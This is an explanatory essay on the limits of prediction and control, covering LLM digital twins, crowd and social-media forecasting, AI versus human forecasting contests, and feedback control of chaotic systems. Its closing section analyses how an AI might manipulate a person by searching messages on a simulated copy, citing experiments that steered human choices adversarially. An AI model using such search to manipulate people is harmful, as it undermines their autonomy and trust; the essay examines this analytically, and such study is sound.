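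The same split appears in behavioural experiments that *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed from the original Twin-2K-500 predictions. In a framing experiment, people choose differently depending on whether the question describes an option in terms of gains or losses. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for people), but within each version of the question, the correlation between people's choices and their twins' was 0.003. The twins could therefore have predicted roughly how the wording would change the average answer, but not which people would give unusual answers. In personality tests, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that most models stayed close to general expectations about how people score, with GPT-4 a partial exception.

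None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026, but there is evidence that the twins' weakness is partly due to the method. Ahn and colleagues gave the same personal records to a standard statistical technique, ridge regression, and trained it on other participants' answers to each question. It reached an R² of 0.15 on Twin-2K-500, about three times the language model's score. The comparison is uneven because the language model was not given anyone's answers to those questions, but it still shows that the records contained much more information about individuals than the twins used. Training the language models on people's earlier answers in one case made their answers vary almost as much as real people's, but both of the retrained models that Ahn and colleagues examined became worse at predicting who would deviate on which question.

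Data on the exact question helped most. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of their stable, question-specific deviations, compared with about 10% for the language model. In the Dutch contest, people's stated plans to have children were more useful than decades of records about their jobs, homes and families. A forecaster who can ask people directly, or has watched them face the same choice before, may therefore need much less data and computing power than one who infers the answer from everything else about them.

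## How well crowds and world events can be predicted

As with turnout in the town of independent voters, a forecaster can often predict a crowd without being able to predict its members. Suppose that each of a million people independently has a 2% chance of buying a certain book this year. The expected number of buyers is 20,000, and the standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

The total will almost always fall between 19,600 and 20,400.

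A shared influence, like the storm on polling day, can destroy this precision. Suppose everyone reads the same critic, who is equally likely to love or hate the book. Praise would raise each reader's chance of buying it to 3.4%, and scorn would lower it to 0.6%. The average chance is still 2%, but the total will be about 34,000 or 6,000. The standard deviation is 14,000, a hundred times what it was before. A forecaster who finds out what the critic thinks can predict the total precisely again.

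### When people copy one another

Imitation is harder to deal with, because the common influence comes from within the crowd and doesn't yet exist at the time of the forecast. Imagine two new restaurants side by side, with one customer in each. Each new arrival picks a restaurant with a probability equal to that restaurant's share of the customers so far. After 1,000 arrivals, the number who chose the left-hand restaurant is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. If they had tossed coins instead, that number would almost certainly have been between 450 and 550.

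Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The first few customers strongly affect the outcome, and later ones affect it less and less. Nobody can predict the final shares before the restaurants open, but someone who has watched the first 100 arrivals can usually predict them to within about 10 percentage points.

Real people also have their own tastes, which limit how much they copy others. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much imitation matters by letting the same music market develop several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands for free.

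The researchers put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each of the two experiments had about 7,000 people, so each world had about 700 visitors. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the visitors in the worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

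In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few popular songs than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, each about the size of a world. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where popularity was more visible. The most popular songs in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the New York Times that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

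Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have "inherent limits" on predictability, however much skill or information a forecaster has. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that knowing the songs and the population's general tastes isn't enough. The worlds contained different people, and someone who knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival could have predicted more. In the first experiment, each world also had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a handful of early visitors could change the ranking. But the differences between worlds had levelled off by the end, which suggests that more visitors would not have removed them.

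Salganik and Watts then tested whether false information could have the same effect. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed it to new visitors as if it were real. Among 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so imitation did not completely override taste.

### How far a post will spread

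Social media companies have far more data than Salganik and colleagues had. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before someone posted it. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

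Facts about the content, such as its subject and how well the same link had done before, gave an R² well below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as follower count, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts on the person's last 200 tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. That average alone predicted almost as well as everything combined.

Martin and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining variation is chance, because adding information had stopped improving the predictions. They also point to an earlier model that explained only about a third of the variation, although its predictions were right on average. Neither is strong evidence. Forecasts can be right on average and still ignore useful information. The models had only a crude description of each link, based on its website, subject category and title, so a program that could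 tell whether a joke was funny might have done better.

They therefore also simulated the process. In an artificial network of seven million users, posts spread like an infection. Each post had an infectiousness, *R*₀, which was the average number of further users that each sharer passed it on to. The researchers ran each case 1,000 times, starting the same post from the same user, to see how much the outcome varied by chance alone. When every post was equally infectious, a predictor who knew everything except the chance events reached an R² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60.

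This result is surprising, since differences between posts should give a predictor more information. The likely explanation is that the more infectious posts occasionally produce enormous cascades, and luck largely determines which of them do. Small errors in estimating a post's infectiousness also made predictions much less accurate. Even with identical posts, raising the error from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

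This ceiling, like the simulated one for Dutch births, depends on what the predictor knows. Someone who also knew who was online and what mood they were in could predict more accurately, but nobody has that information about millions of people in advance.

Forecasters do much better once a post has begun to spread. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and compare it to predicting a film's total earnings after its opening weekend. A studio can use such a forecast to adjust its advertising, but not to decide which film to make.

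### Revolutions and crashes

People also imitate each other in revolutions, where the stakes are much higher, because joining a protest is safer when many others have already joined. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who will each riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person will riot alone, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter needed two instead, the crowd would be hard to distinguish from the original with an opinion poll, but only the first person would riot.

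The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. People under a dictatorship hide their opposition, so even they don't know how many others would join a protest. In a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Forecasters also have few revolutions and crashes to learn from, and conditions change from one to the next. People can usually explain such an event convincingly after it happens. Xu and colleagues quote a saying that no economic theory can predict a crisis, but many can explain one.

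The risk of upheaval is easier to predict than its date. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model with only a few variables, including a country's type of government and its infant mortality. It was over 80% accurate at distinguishing countries that would become unstable within two years from those that would not. But when an event is rare, even an accurate model produces many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 cases end in upheaval, and a model classifies 80% of both kinds correctly. It will identify 16 upheavals and raise 196 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings will come true. The warnings are still useful to an aid agency deciding where to store supplies, since the risk where the model gives a warning is almost four times the average. They are much less useful to someone whose plan depends on a particular government falling in a particular month.

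### Does history turn on small accidents?

In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Some historians believe that the First World War might not have happened without that wrong turn. Others argue that rival alliances and military plans made a major war likely, and that a different crisis would have started it. Historians cannot test these views by rerunning 1914 in the way that Salganik and colleagues reran their music market.

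Assassination attempts come closer to an experiment, because luck often determines whether a bullet hits. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt failed. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. A small accident can therefore change a country's government, but its effect depends on how much power one person holds.

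Other developments seem much less sensitive to accidents. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. If one inventor had died young, someone else would probably have made much the same thing within years. A forecaster might have predicted that somebody would invent the telephone without being able to say who or when.

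The dispute is partly about how much detail a prediction should include. Small accidents may decide who rules a country in a given year while barely affecting whether it industrialises. But separating details from broad trends doesn't fully settle the dispute, because a single decision in a nuclear crisis could change both.

### What forecasting contests found before AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 82,361 forecasts by 284 experts, who estimated the chances of events such as wars, elections and economic growth. On average the experts did little better than chance, and most did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas beat those who relied on one big theory.

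People could do much better than the 2005 results, which means political forecasting was not yet close to its limit. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament with questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. After the first year, the researchers picked out the best 2% of the volunteers and called them "superforecasters". This group kept its lead in the second year. If its members had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average.

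### How AI forecasters compare

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. It combines the forecasts of its ten best bots into one forecast, does the same for ten professionals, and scores both on the same questions. Questions in spring 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The site hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

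The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the right answer a probability about 22% higher, such as 61% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these average scores for the bots:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
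| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the best systems are much better than typical ones.

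AI systems have also won a contest open to everyone, taking the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A few weeks before the end, a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. One contest involves a good deal of luck, so the comparison with the professional team is better evidence of general skill.

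The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already caught up in May on questions that a program generates from data such as share prices and conflict counts. By July Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction websites, which are more often about unusual, one-off events.

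However, the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The prediction websites also publish running forecasts, and a system can score well partly by staying close to them. The Metaculus comparison avoids the first problem because both teams forecast the same questions at the same time.

### Forecasts further ahead

Accuracy usually falls as forecasts reach further ahead, even without chaos. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points, and the lead drifts at random by about 1 point a week. After four weeks it will typically have moved by 2 points (√4), so the candidate has about a 93% chance of winning an election held then. After 25 weeks it will typically have moved by 5 points, and the chance falls to about 73%. The best forecast moves towards 50% as the election gets further away.

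Skilled forecasters can make useful predictions further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. But in Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

How quickly forecasts lose accuracy as they look further ahead depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that an expert can recognise.

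The recent contests haven't tested AI forecasts over such long periods. Metaculus's spring questions all had answers by the end of May, within about five months of the tournament's start. At forecasting years ahead, AI systems may be as good as professionals, or much better or worse.

### Are trained people already near the limit?

When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, the best bots were about 18 points behind the professionals. The bots have since caught up but have not clearly moved ahead, so the prediction still holds, though it may not for long. We would see a tie if people and bots had both reached the limit of how well these events can be predicted, but also if the bots were still improving and just happened to be passing the human level now. Their gain between spring and summer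 2026 was too small to show whether they were still improving.

The contests also mix subjects such as company results, science and sport, so a tie across them is only indirect evidence about predicting elections and wars. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

A forecasting contest can only rank forecasters against each other, and its scores alone don't show how close anyone is to the limit of what can be predicted. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

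Disagreements between forecasters are more informative, because two forecasters who both make the best possible use of the same information must give the same probabilities. In spring 2026 the two Metaculus teams were nearly level on average, but Metaculus's published margin of error implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points per question. At least one team therefore often fell short of the limit, because it either lacked some available information or used it badly. The shortfall may be small, however. A rough calculation suggests that averaging the two teams' probabilities would have beaten their average score by less than a point per question.

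Contests of this size would also miss a small advantage. The spring comparison had 99 questions, but with differences of 18 points from question to question, it would take about 2,500 to reliably detect a true lead of one point. Whether such a lead counts as "meaningfully" better depends on how it is used. It would hardly matter to a diplomat preparing for one summit, but could be valuable to a trader placing thousands of bets.

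Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, asks whether there are limits to forecasting that neither people nor AI can cross. The current tie between people and AI is weak evidence of such a limit, because both rely on much the same information. The bots search the same news that professionals read, and much of a language model's knowledge comes from human writing. Neither people nor AI can use a fact that nobody has published, such as a general's private plan for a coup.

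Researchers could distinguish a shortage of information from a true ceiling on accuracy by changing one thing at a time. They could first give successive AI models the same documents. If accuracy stopped improving, the documents would probably contain little more of use. Researchers could then give the same models new information, such as daily shipping records for the question about Tesla or private interviews with officials for a question about a coup. If forecasts improved a lot, the tie had reflected the limits of public information. If they barely improved after many different kinds of information were added, a true ceiling would become much more likely, at least for those questions that far ahead.

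## Steering a system without predicting it far ahead

Forecasting contests score people on events they can only watch. Someone who can act while events unfold often has an easier task, because they can keep correcting the path and don't need to foresee it. If a driver on a motorway locked the steering wheel, nobody could calculate where the car would be a minute later, and it would soon leave the road. The driver stays in lane for hours by looking ahead and making small adjustments. Engineers call this feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring a system's state and correcting small deviations before they grow.

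### Gwern Branwen's reply on pinball

Heninger concludes in the pinball essay that nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently well, because nobody can predict the ball beyond about 12 bounces. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this doesn't follow, because the calculation describes a ball that nobody touches. A player can catch the ball on a flipper, which wipes out the accumulated error, and then aim it up a ramp that brings it back to the flippers. Branwen claims that experts can play for days without losing a ball, and that they stop mainly because of fatigue. Even if "days" is an exaggeration, a half-hour game contains far more than 12 bounces. Heninger had described the same strategy, but treated it as a way of avoiding chaos, not as an objection to the conclusion.

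Branwen adds that a controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes if it reacts very quickly, while a slow one needs better forecasts or stronger pushes.

Branwen also overgeneralizes when he argues that a system that is extremely sensitive in some places must be insensitive in others, and that a controller can therefore keep to the calm regions. Pinball tables do have calm regions, but the number-doubling rule has none, because errors double wherever the number is. In a system like that, the controller has to work where small errors grow quickly.

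### How small pushes can control chaos

The mathematician John von Neumann expected that we could steer a system without predicting it far ahead. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote him as saying around 1950, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." The physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in lectures in 1985. He argued that a small push to a chaotic system only produces a different chaotic motion, so such a system generally can't be predicted or controlled. According to Dubé and Després, most scientists would have agreed with Dyson until 1990.

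That year Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, published a method that does what von Neumann had imagined. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating patterns that the system would follow for ever if it started exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance. The method has four steps:

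1. Record the system's behaviour and find an unstable orbit that would be useful.
2. Measure how fast the system moves away from that orbit, and how a small change in some adjustable setting affects its next state.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the orbit by itself.
4. From then on, change the setting slightly at every step to push the system back.

The controller needs no equations for the system, since recorded data are enough for the first two steps.

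A one-line rule shows how this works. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with

*r* · *x*(1 − *x*)

Biologists use this rule as a simple model of an animal population, with *x* as the population's size relative to the maximum and *r* as its growth rate. At *r* = 3.9 the rule is chaotic. It has a fixed point at *x*\* = 2.9/3.9 ≈ 0.744, which means that a population of exactly this size stays the same. If the population is off by a small error *e*, the next error is about −1.9*e*. The error changes sign and nearly doubles at each step. An error of 0.001 grows like this:

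| Step | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if nobody intervenes | 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.007 | −0.025 | −0.094 | −0.356 |

Within ten steps, a forecast that the population would stay at 0.744 has become worthless.

Now suppose that someone can adjust *r* a little. Near the fixed point, raising *r* by an amount δ*r* raises the next value of *x* by *x*\*(1 − *x*\*) δ*r*, or about 0.19 δ*r*. To cancel an error that would otherwise become −1.9*e*, the controller needs 0.19 δ*r* = 1.9*e*, so

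δ*r* ≈ 10*e*

For an error of 0.001, the controller raises *r* from 3.9 to 3.91 for one step. This reduces the error to about 0.000009, and a second correction reduces it to below a billionth.

Real controllers measure imperfectly, but this matters much less to them than to a forecaster. If each measurement is wrong by up to 0.001, each correction leaves an error of up to about 0.002. The controller then measures again and corrects that error before it grows. A controller can therefore hold the population within about 0.002 of its target indefinitely, using the same instrument that gives a forecaster fewer than ten useful steps.

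Ott and colleagues tested their method on a computer. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used it on a thin metal ribbon whose stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. They switched the ribbon between two orbits at will. By 1999 researchers had also applied such methods to lasers, chemical reactions and irregular heartbeats.

Ott and colleagues call chaos "a great advantage" for a controller. Small pushes can only slightly change a system that already repeats a stable pattern, but in a chaotic system they can select among many different patterns. With *r* near 3.8, Dubé and Després made the population rule repeat every 1, 2, 4, 5 and then 7 steps, holding each pattern for 2,000 steps, without changing *r* by more than 0.1%. The controller can choose only among patterns that the system already contains. Small pushes would not hold the population steady at 0.5, for example,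 because at *r* = 3.9 the rule has no fixed point there.

The wait in step 3 can also be long, and it grows as the permitted changes get smaller. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) showed how to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to steer it towards a chosen state. Under the number-doubling rule, for example, the binary digits from the 21st onwards determine where the number will be after 20 steps. Rewriting those digits can send the number to any chosen destination while changing its starting value by less than a millionth. Doing this in one move requires knowing the number very precisely. Someone with less precise measurements, or with a noisy system, has to make corrections along the way.

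### How much a controller has to measure

Feedback needs a steady supply of information, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. In the simplest case, the system multiplies each error by a constant *a* at every step. If *a* is greater than 1, no controller can keep the error bounded with fewer than log₂ *a* bits of information per step on average. Each step stretches the range of possible states by a factor of *a*, so the incoming information has to shrink it by at least as much.

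The population rule isn't linear, but the theorem still applies close to its fixed point. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts a result that the growth rates next to such a point determine the smallest data rate for holding a system there. The sign of the error doesn't affect the calculation, so the minimum is

log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.93 bits per step

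Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a single bit per step is enough whenever *a* is between 1 and 2. The controller only has to learn whether the error is positive or negative. Suppose it knows that the error is somewhere between −*C* and *C*. The sign reveals which half of that range contains the error, and the controller corrects for the middle of that half. The remaining error is at most *C*/2, which grows to 0.95*C* by the next step. If random disturbances add up to *B* each time, the possible error keeps shrinking until it reaches

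*B*/(1 − 1.9/2) = 20*B*

With disturbances of up to 0.0001, a controller that receives one bit of information per step keeps the population within 0.002 of its target. A controller that measured the state exactly could keep it within about 0.0001, so extra information still improves control.

Occasional large shocks would defeat this simple scheme, because the controller would keep operating as if the error were small. Kostina and colleagues solve the problem by using some of the bits to check whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the state again.

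The theorem also explains why a noise floor prevents long-range forecasting but not control. To follow the uncontrolled population for 100 steps, a forecaster would need about 93 extra bits of precision at the start, or 28 more decimal places, which no instrument can supply. The controller needs about the same amount of information in total, but gets it one bit at a time by measuring errors that are large enough to detect.

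The data rate needed to control a system grows with the number of directions in which it is unstable, because the errors' growth rates add up. A system with 1,000 independent errors that each double every second needs at least 1,000 bits per second and some way to act on all of them. Holding a complicated system near one point is a different problem from keeping it within a region or bringing it back from anywhere. Dubnov (2026) warns in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* that adding up the growth rates of a nonlinear system doesn't automatically give the data rate needed to control it. So nobody can calculate how many bits per second it would take to steer a person or a society.

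### Plasmas and pendulums

Fusion researchers routinely control a turbulent system without predicting it far ahead. A tokamak is a ring-shaped reactor in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles. In many tokamaks, the plasma would drift up or down and hit the wall within a fraction of a second if left alone. To keep it in place, control systems measure its position thousands of times a second and adjust the currents in the magnets. They steer a few large-scale quantities, such as the plasma's position and shape, even though the paths of individual particles stay unpredictable. Control sometimes fails, and the plasma then collapses suddenly.

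It is sometimes possible to make a system stable without measuring it at all. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951 why it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light rod of length *l*, the condition is

*A*²ω² > 2*gl*

where *A* is the distance the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a 20 cm rod and an *A* of 1 cm, about 32 vibrations per second are enough. This doesn't contradict the data-rate theorem, because the vibration changes the system so that small errors die out by themselves. An agent that can redesign its surroundings may need neither forecasts nor constant corrections.

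### Delay, access and lost contact

Feedback works only if the controller senses and acts before errors grow too large. In the population example, suppose measurements are wrong by up to 0.001 and arrive two steps late. By the time a correction takes effect, the error may be almost 0.007. A controller that can change *r* by at most 0.06 can cancel errors only up to about 0.006, so it may lose control. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, developed a method that helps slow controllers by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance. This replaces speed with prediction, as Branwen suggests, but only over short delays. The controller still has to forecast as far ahead as its reaction time, and chaos limits how long that time can be.

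The controller must also be able to reach the source of the errors, or at least their effects. AI Impacts argue that this rules out complete control of a brain. If chaos amplifies the random motion of molecules until it affects behaviour, cancelling it would take atom-sized inputs at particular places inside the brain, which nobody can supply by talking to someone. But they allow that if some middle level of the brain isn't chaotic, the molecular noise averages out there, and the main remaining uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might control.

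The argument is convincing for the exact firing of neurons, but weaker for behaviour. A controller doesn't have to cancel a disturbance at its source if it can see the result in time to correct it. When a driver takes a wrong turn, a navigation app calculates a new route, whatever happened in the driver's brain. But some actions leave no time for correction. For example, a remark that reveals a secret can't be taken back.

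Dubé and Després were cautious about controlling brains. They wrote that early euphoria had given way to "a healthy skepticism" because complex natural systems are noisy and often not chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. A living system's settings may also drift, so the controller has to keep relearning how the system responds.

A controller's influence also fades after it is switched off. *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) describes a simulation of the population rule at exactly *r* = 3.9, with changes to *r* limited to 0.06. The researchers switched the controller on at about step 35, and it took hold some 18 steps later, when the system came close enough to the fixed point. They switched it off at about step 95, and the system stayed regular until about step 148, then became chaotic again. It probably stayed regular that long because the simulation's only noise was the computer's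 rounding, and errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ take some 50 steps to become visible. An error of 0.001 would have taken fewer than ten.

A single push can have a lasting effect if the system has several stable states, just as a light switch stays where someone flips it. Without such states, the controller has to keep acting on the system or its influence will disappear. Even under constant control, a rare large shock can knock the system off the orbit where the controller is keeping it. Ott and colleagues found that a noisy system then behaves chaotically until it happens to return near that orbit, when the controller can regain control.

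### When others push back

Unlike a pinball, other agents can resist being steered, because they have goals and use feedback too. Suppose a saboteur secretly warms a room by 2 degrees once a day, and a thermostat halves any deviation every ten minutes. An hour after each warming, only about 0.03 degrees of it is left. The thermostat does this without predicting the saboteur or even detecting that anyone is interfering. A simple controller that acts often can therefore undo the work of a much more intelligent one that acts rarely.

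The saboteur could do better by disabling the thermostat, making one large change that the heating system can't reverse, or acting as often as the thermostat does. A contest between two controllers therefore depends on their speed, power and ability to damage each other, as well as on how well they predict. Opponents can also make some of their choices at random, as in matching pennies, so that nobody can prepare for them. Feedback still helps against such an opponent, but only after each choice becomes visible.

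### Plans that work in most futures

A plan needs much less foresight if it doesn't depend on one particular sequence of events. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, and a single failure ruins everything, it works only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the planner notices failures and can try each step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and the plan works 92% of the time, even though the planner is no better at predicting any single attempt. The improvement disappears if the attempts all fail for the same reason, or if the first failure alerts someone who blocks the next attempt.

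Planners can also choose actions that are useful whatever happens. Branwen uses hurricanes as an example. Someone who wants to reduce the damage could try to disrupt storms as they form or steer them later, though neither may be feasible. They could also change taxes and insurance rules decades earlier so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. That policy only requires predicting that hurricanes will keep coming, not the path of any particular storm.

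Robust plans also have costs and limits. A house that can withstand almost any flood costs more than one built for an ordinary year. Planners also have to know the odds. A sea wall built for a storm with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of facing a bigger one within 30 years, or a higher chance if storms are becoming stronger.

### Forecasting or adapting?

People who can change course still benefit from forecasts, but mostly from short ones. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied this trade-off with a mathematical model, which an economics journal published in 2021. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a number *X*, such as a firm's level of production, and wants it to be close to the best level for that period, θ. The loss for the period is

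½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(change in *X*)²

where α measures how costly it is to adjust. Because the cost depends on the square of the change, one sudden large change costs more than many small ones. This gives the decision-maker a reason to look ahead and start adjusting early. New forecasts for all future periods arrive in every period.

The best choice is a weighted average of the current *X* and the expected values of θ in the present and all later periods. The weights on the expected values shrink by a constant factor with each period further ahead. If α is 3, the decision-maker adjusts so reluctantly that *X* follows less than 10% of the variation in θ. Even then, if next year's losses count 95% as much as this year's, the expected value for ten years ahead gets only about 1/400 of the weight of the one for the current year.

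Millner and Heyen then asked how the decision-maker would divide a fixed amount of forecast accuracy among future periods. Most of it went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and almost none to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjusting was very expensive and the distant future was very uncertain. This is because better short-range forecasts become available as the distant future gets closer. When Millner and Heyen ignored this and valued each small improvement separately, long-range forecasts often appeared more valuable.

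This result depends on planners being able to adjust. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) contrasts planners who can revise their decisions with farmers who can't change their crop if the season turns out badly, and so need a forecast that reaches as far as the harvest. The model also leaves out mistakes that nobody can undo, since every wrong choice in it causes a loss, but none prevents later choices.

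Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision-maker's actions don't affect the environment. They consider this reasonable for individuals and firms, but less so for large actors whose choices change what they are trying to predict. Such an actor might need even less foresight, because it could push events towards outcomes it can handle. It might instead need more, because its actions could provoke reactions nobody has seen before.

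## What the limits mean for manipulation

Steering a person usually means persuading them. The strongest fear about AI persuasion is that an AI could simulate someone in detail, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the real person whichever one worked. AI Impacts argues that this is impossible if nobody can emulate a particular human brain. For the same reason, it doubts that an AI could find a special image or text that reliably triggers a chosen reaction. It accepts that a superintelligence might persuade better than people do, but suspects that persuasion has a fairly low limit and that emulating the listener isn't the way to reach it.

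### Searching for the message that works

A manipulator who cannot make an exact copy could still search with a rough model. Suppose that the effects of different messages on one person follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual effects is ρ. If the manipulator tries *k* messages on the model and sends the most promising one, it will beat an average message by about

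ρ × σ × *m*

where *m* is the average highest value in *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.6 for 12 messages and 4.9 for a million. If σ is 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, searching a million messages with a perfect copy gains almost 10 points. The same search with a model whose ρ is 0.2 gains about 2 points.

Noise and chaos in the brain lower ρ but don't make it zero, so a better model still helps. But even a perfect copy is of little use if all the messages have similar effects, and searching a million messages instead of 12 only triples the gain. The strong fear is therefore justified only if a few rare messages have effects far outside the bell curve.

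Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) carried out a small version of such a search in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people in a simple game, trained a second program to steer that network, and then tested the program on 157 new people. The players repeatedly chose between two squares and found out each time whether they had won a reward. The program decided where to put the rewards, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each square. It still got people to choose its target square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network and 50% for someone with no preference.

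The program relied on a model of people in general, which it updated after each choice a player made. The model's accuracy mattered, since a program trained to exploit a standard learning formula instead of human data reached only 58.1% against the network that imitated people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a later contest with a similar task, in which mathematical models of choice shaped people's behaviour better than psychological principles did. But players in Dezfouli's game had no reason to care which square they chose, apart from rewards worth one cent each.

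Specially altered images affect people much less than they affect machines. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people's choices followed the hidden alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 85.3% for a neural network.

A search can also fail because the copy responds differently from the person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they believed something after each message from an AI persuader, then tested whether language models playing the listener responded in the same way. An ordinary language model was persuaded too easily, even by a deliberately naive persuader, so a search on such a copy would favour messages that work only on the copy. A simulator that kept track of linked beliefs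 scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary model. However, another language model gave these scores, and they measure resemblance to people in general rather than to a particular person.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against the same mistake in social science. Simulated people can give realistic survey answers and still respond to an intervention differently from real people. The digital twins described earlier had a related weakness, since they captured average reactions better than individual ones.

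### Three kinds of manipulation

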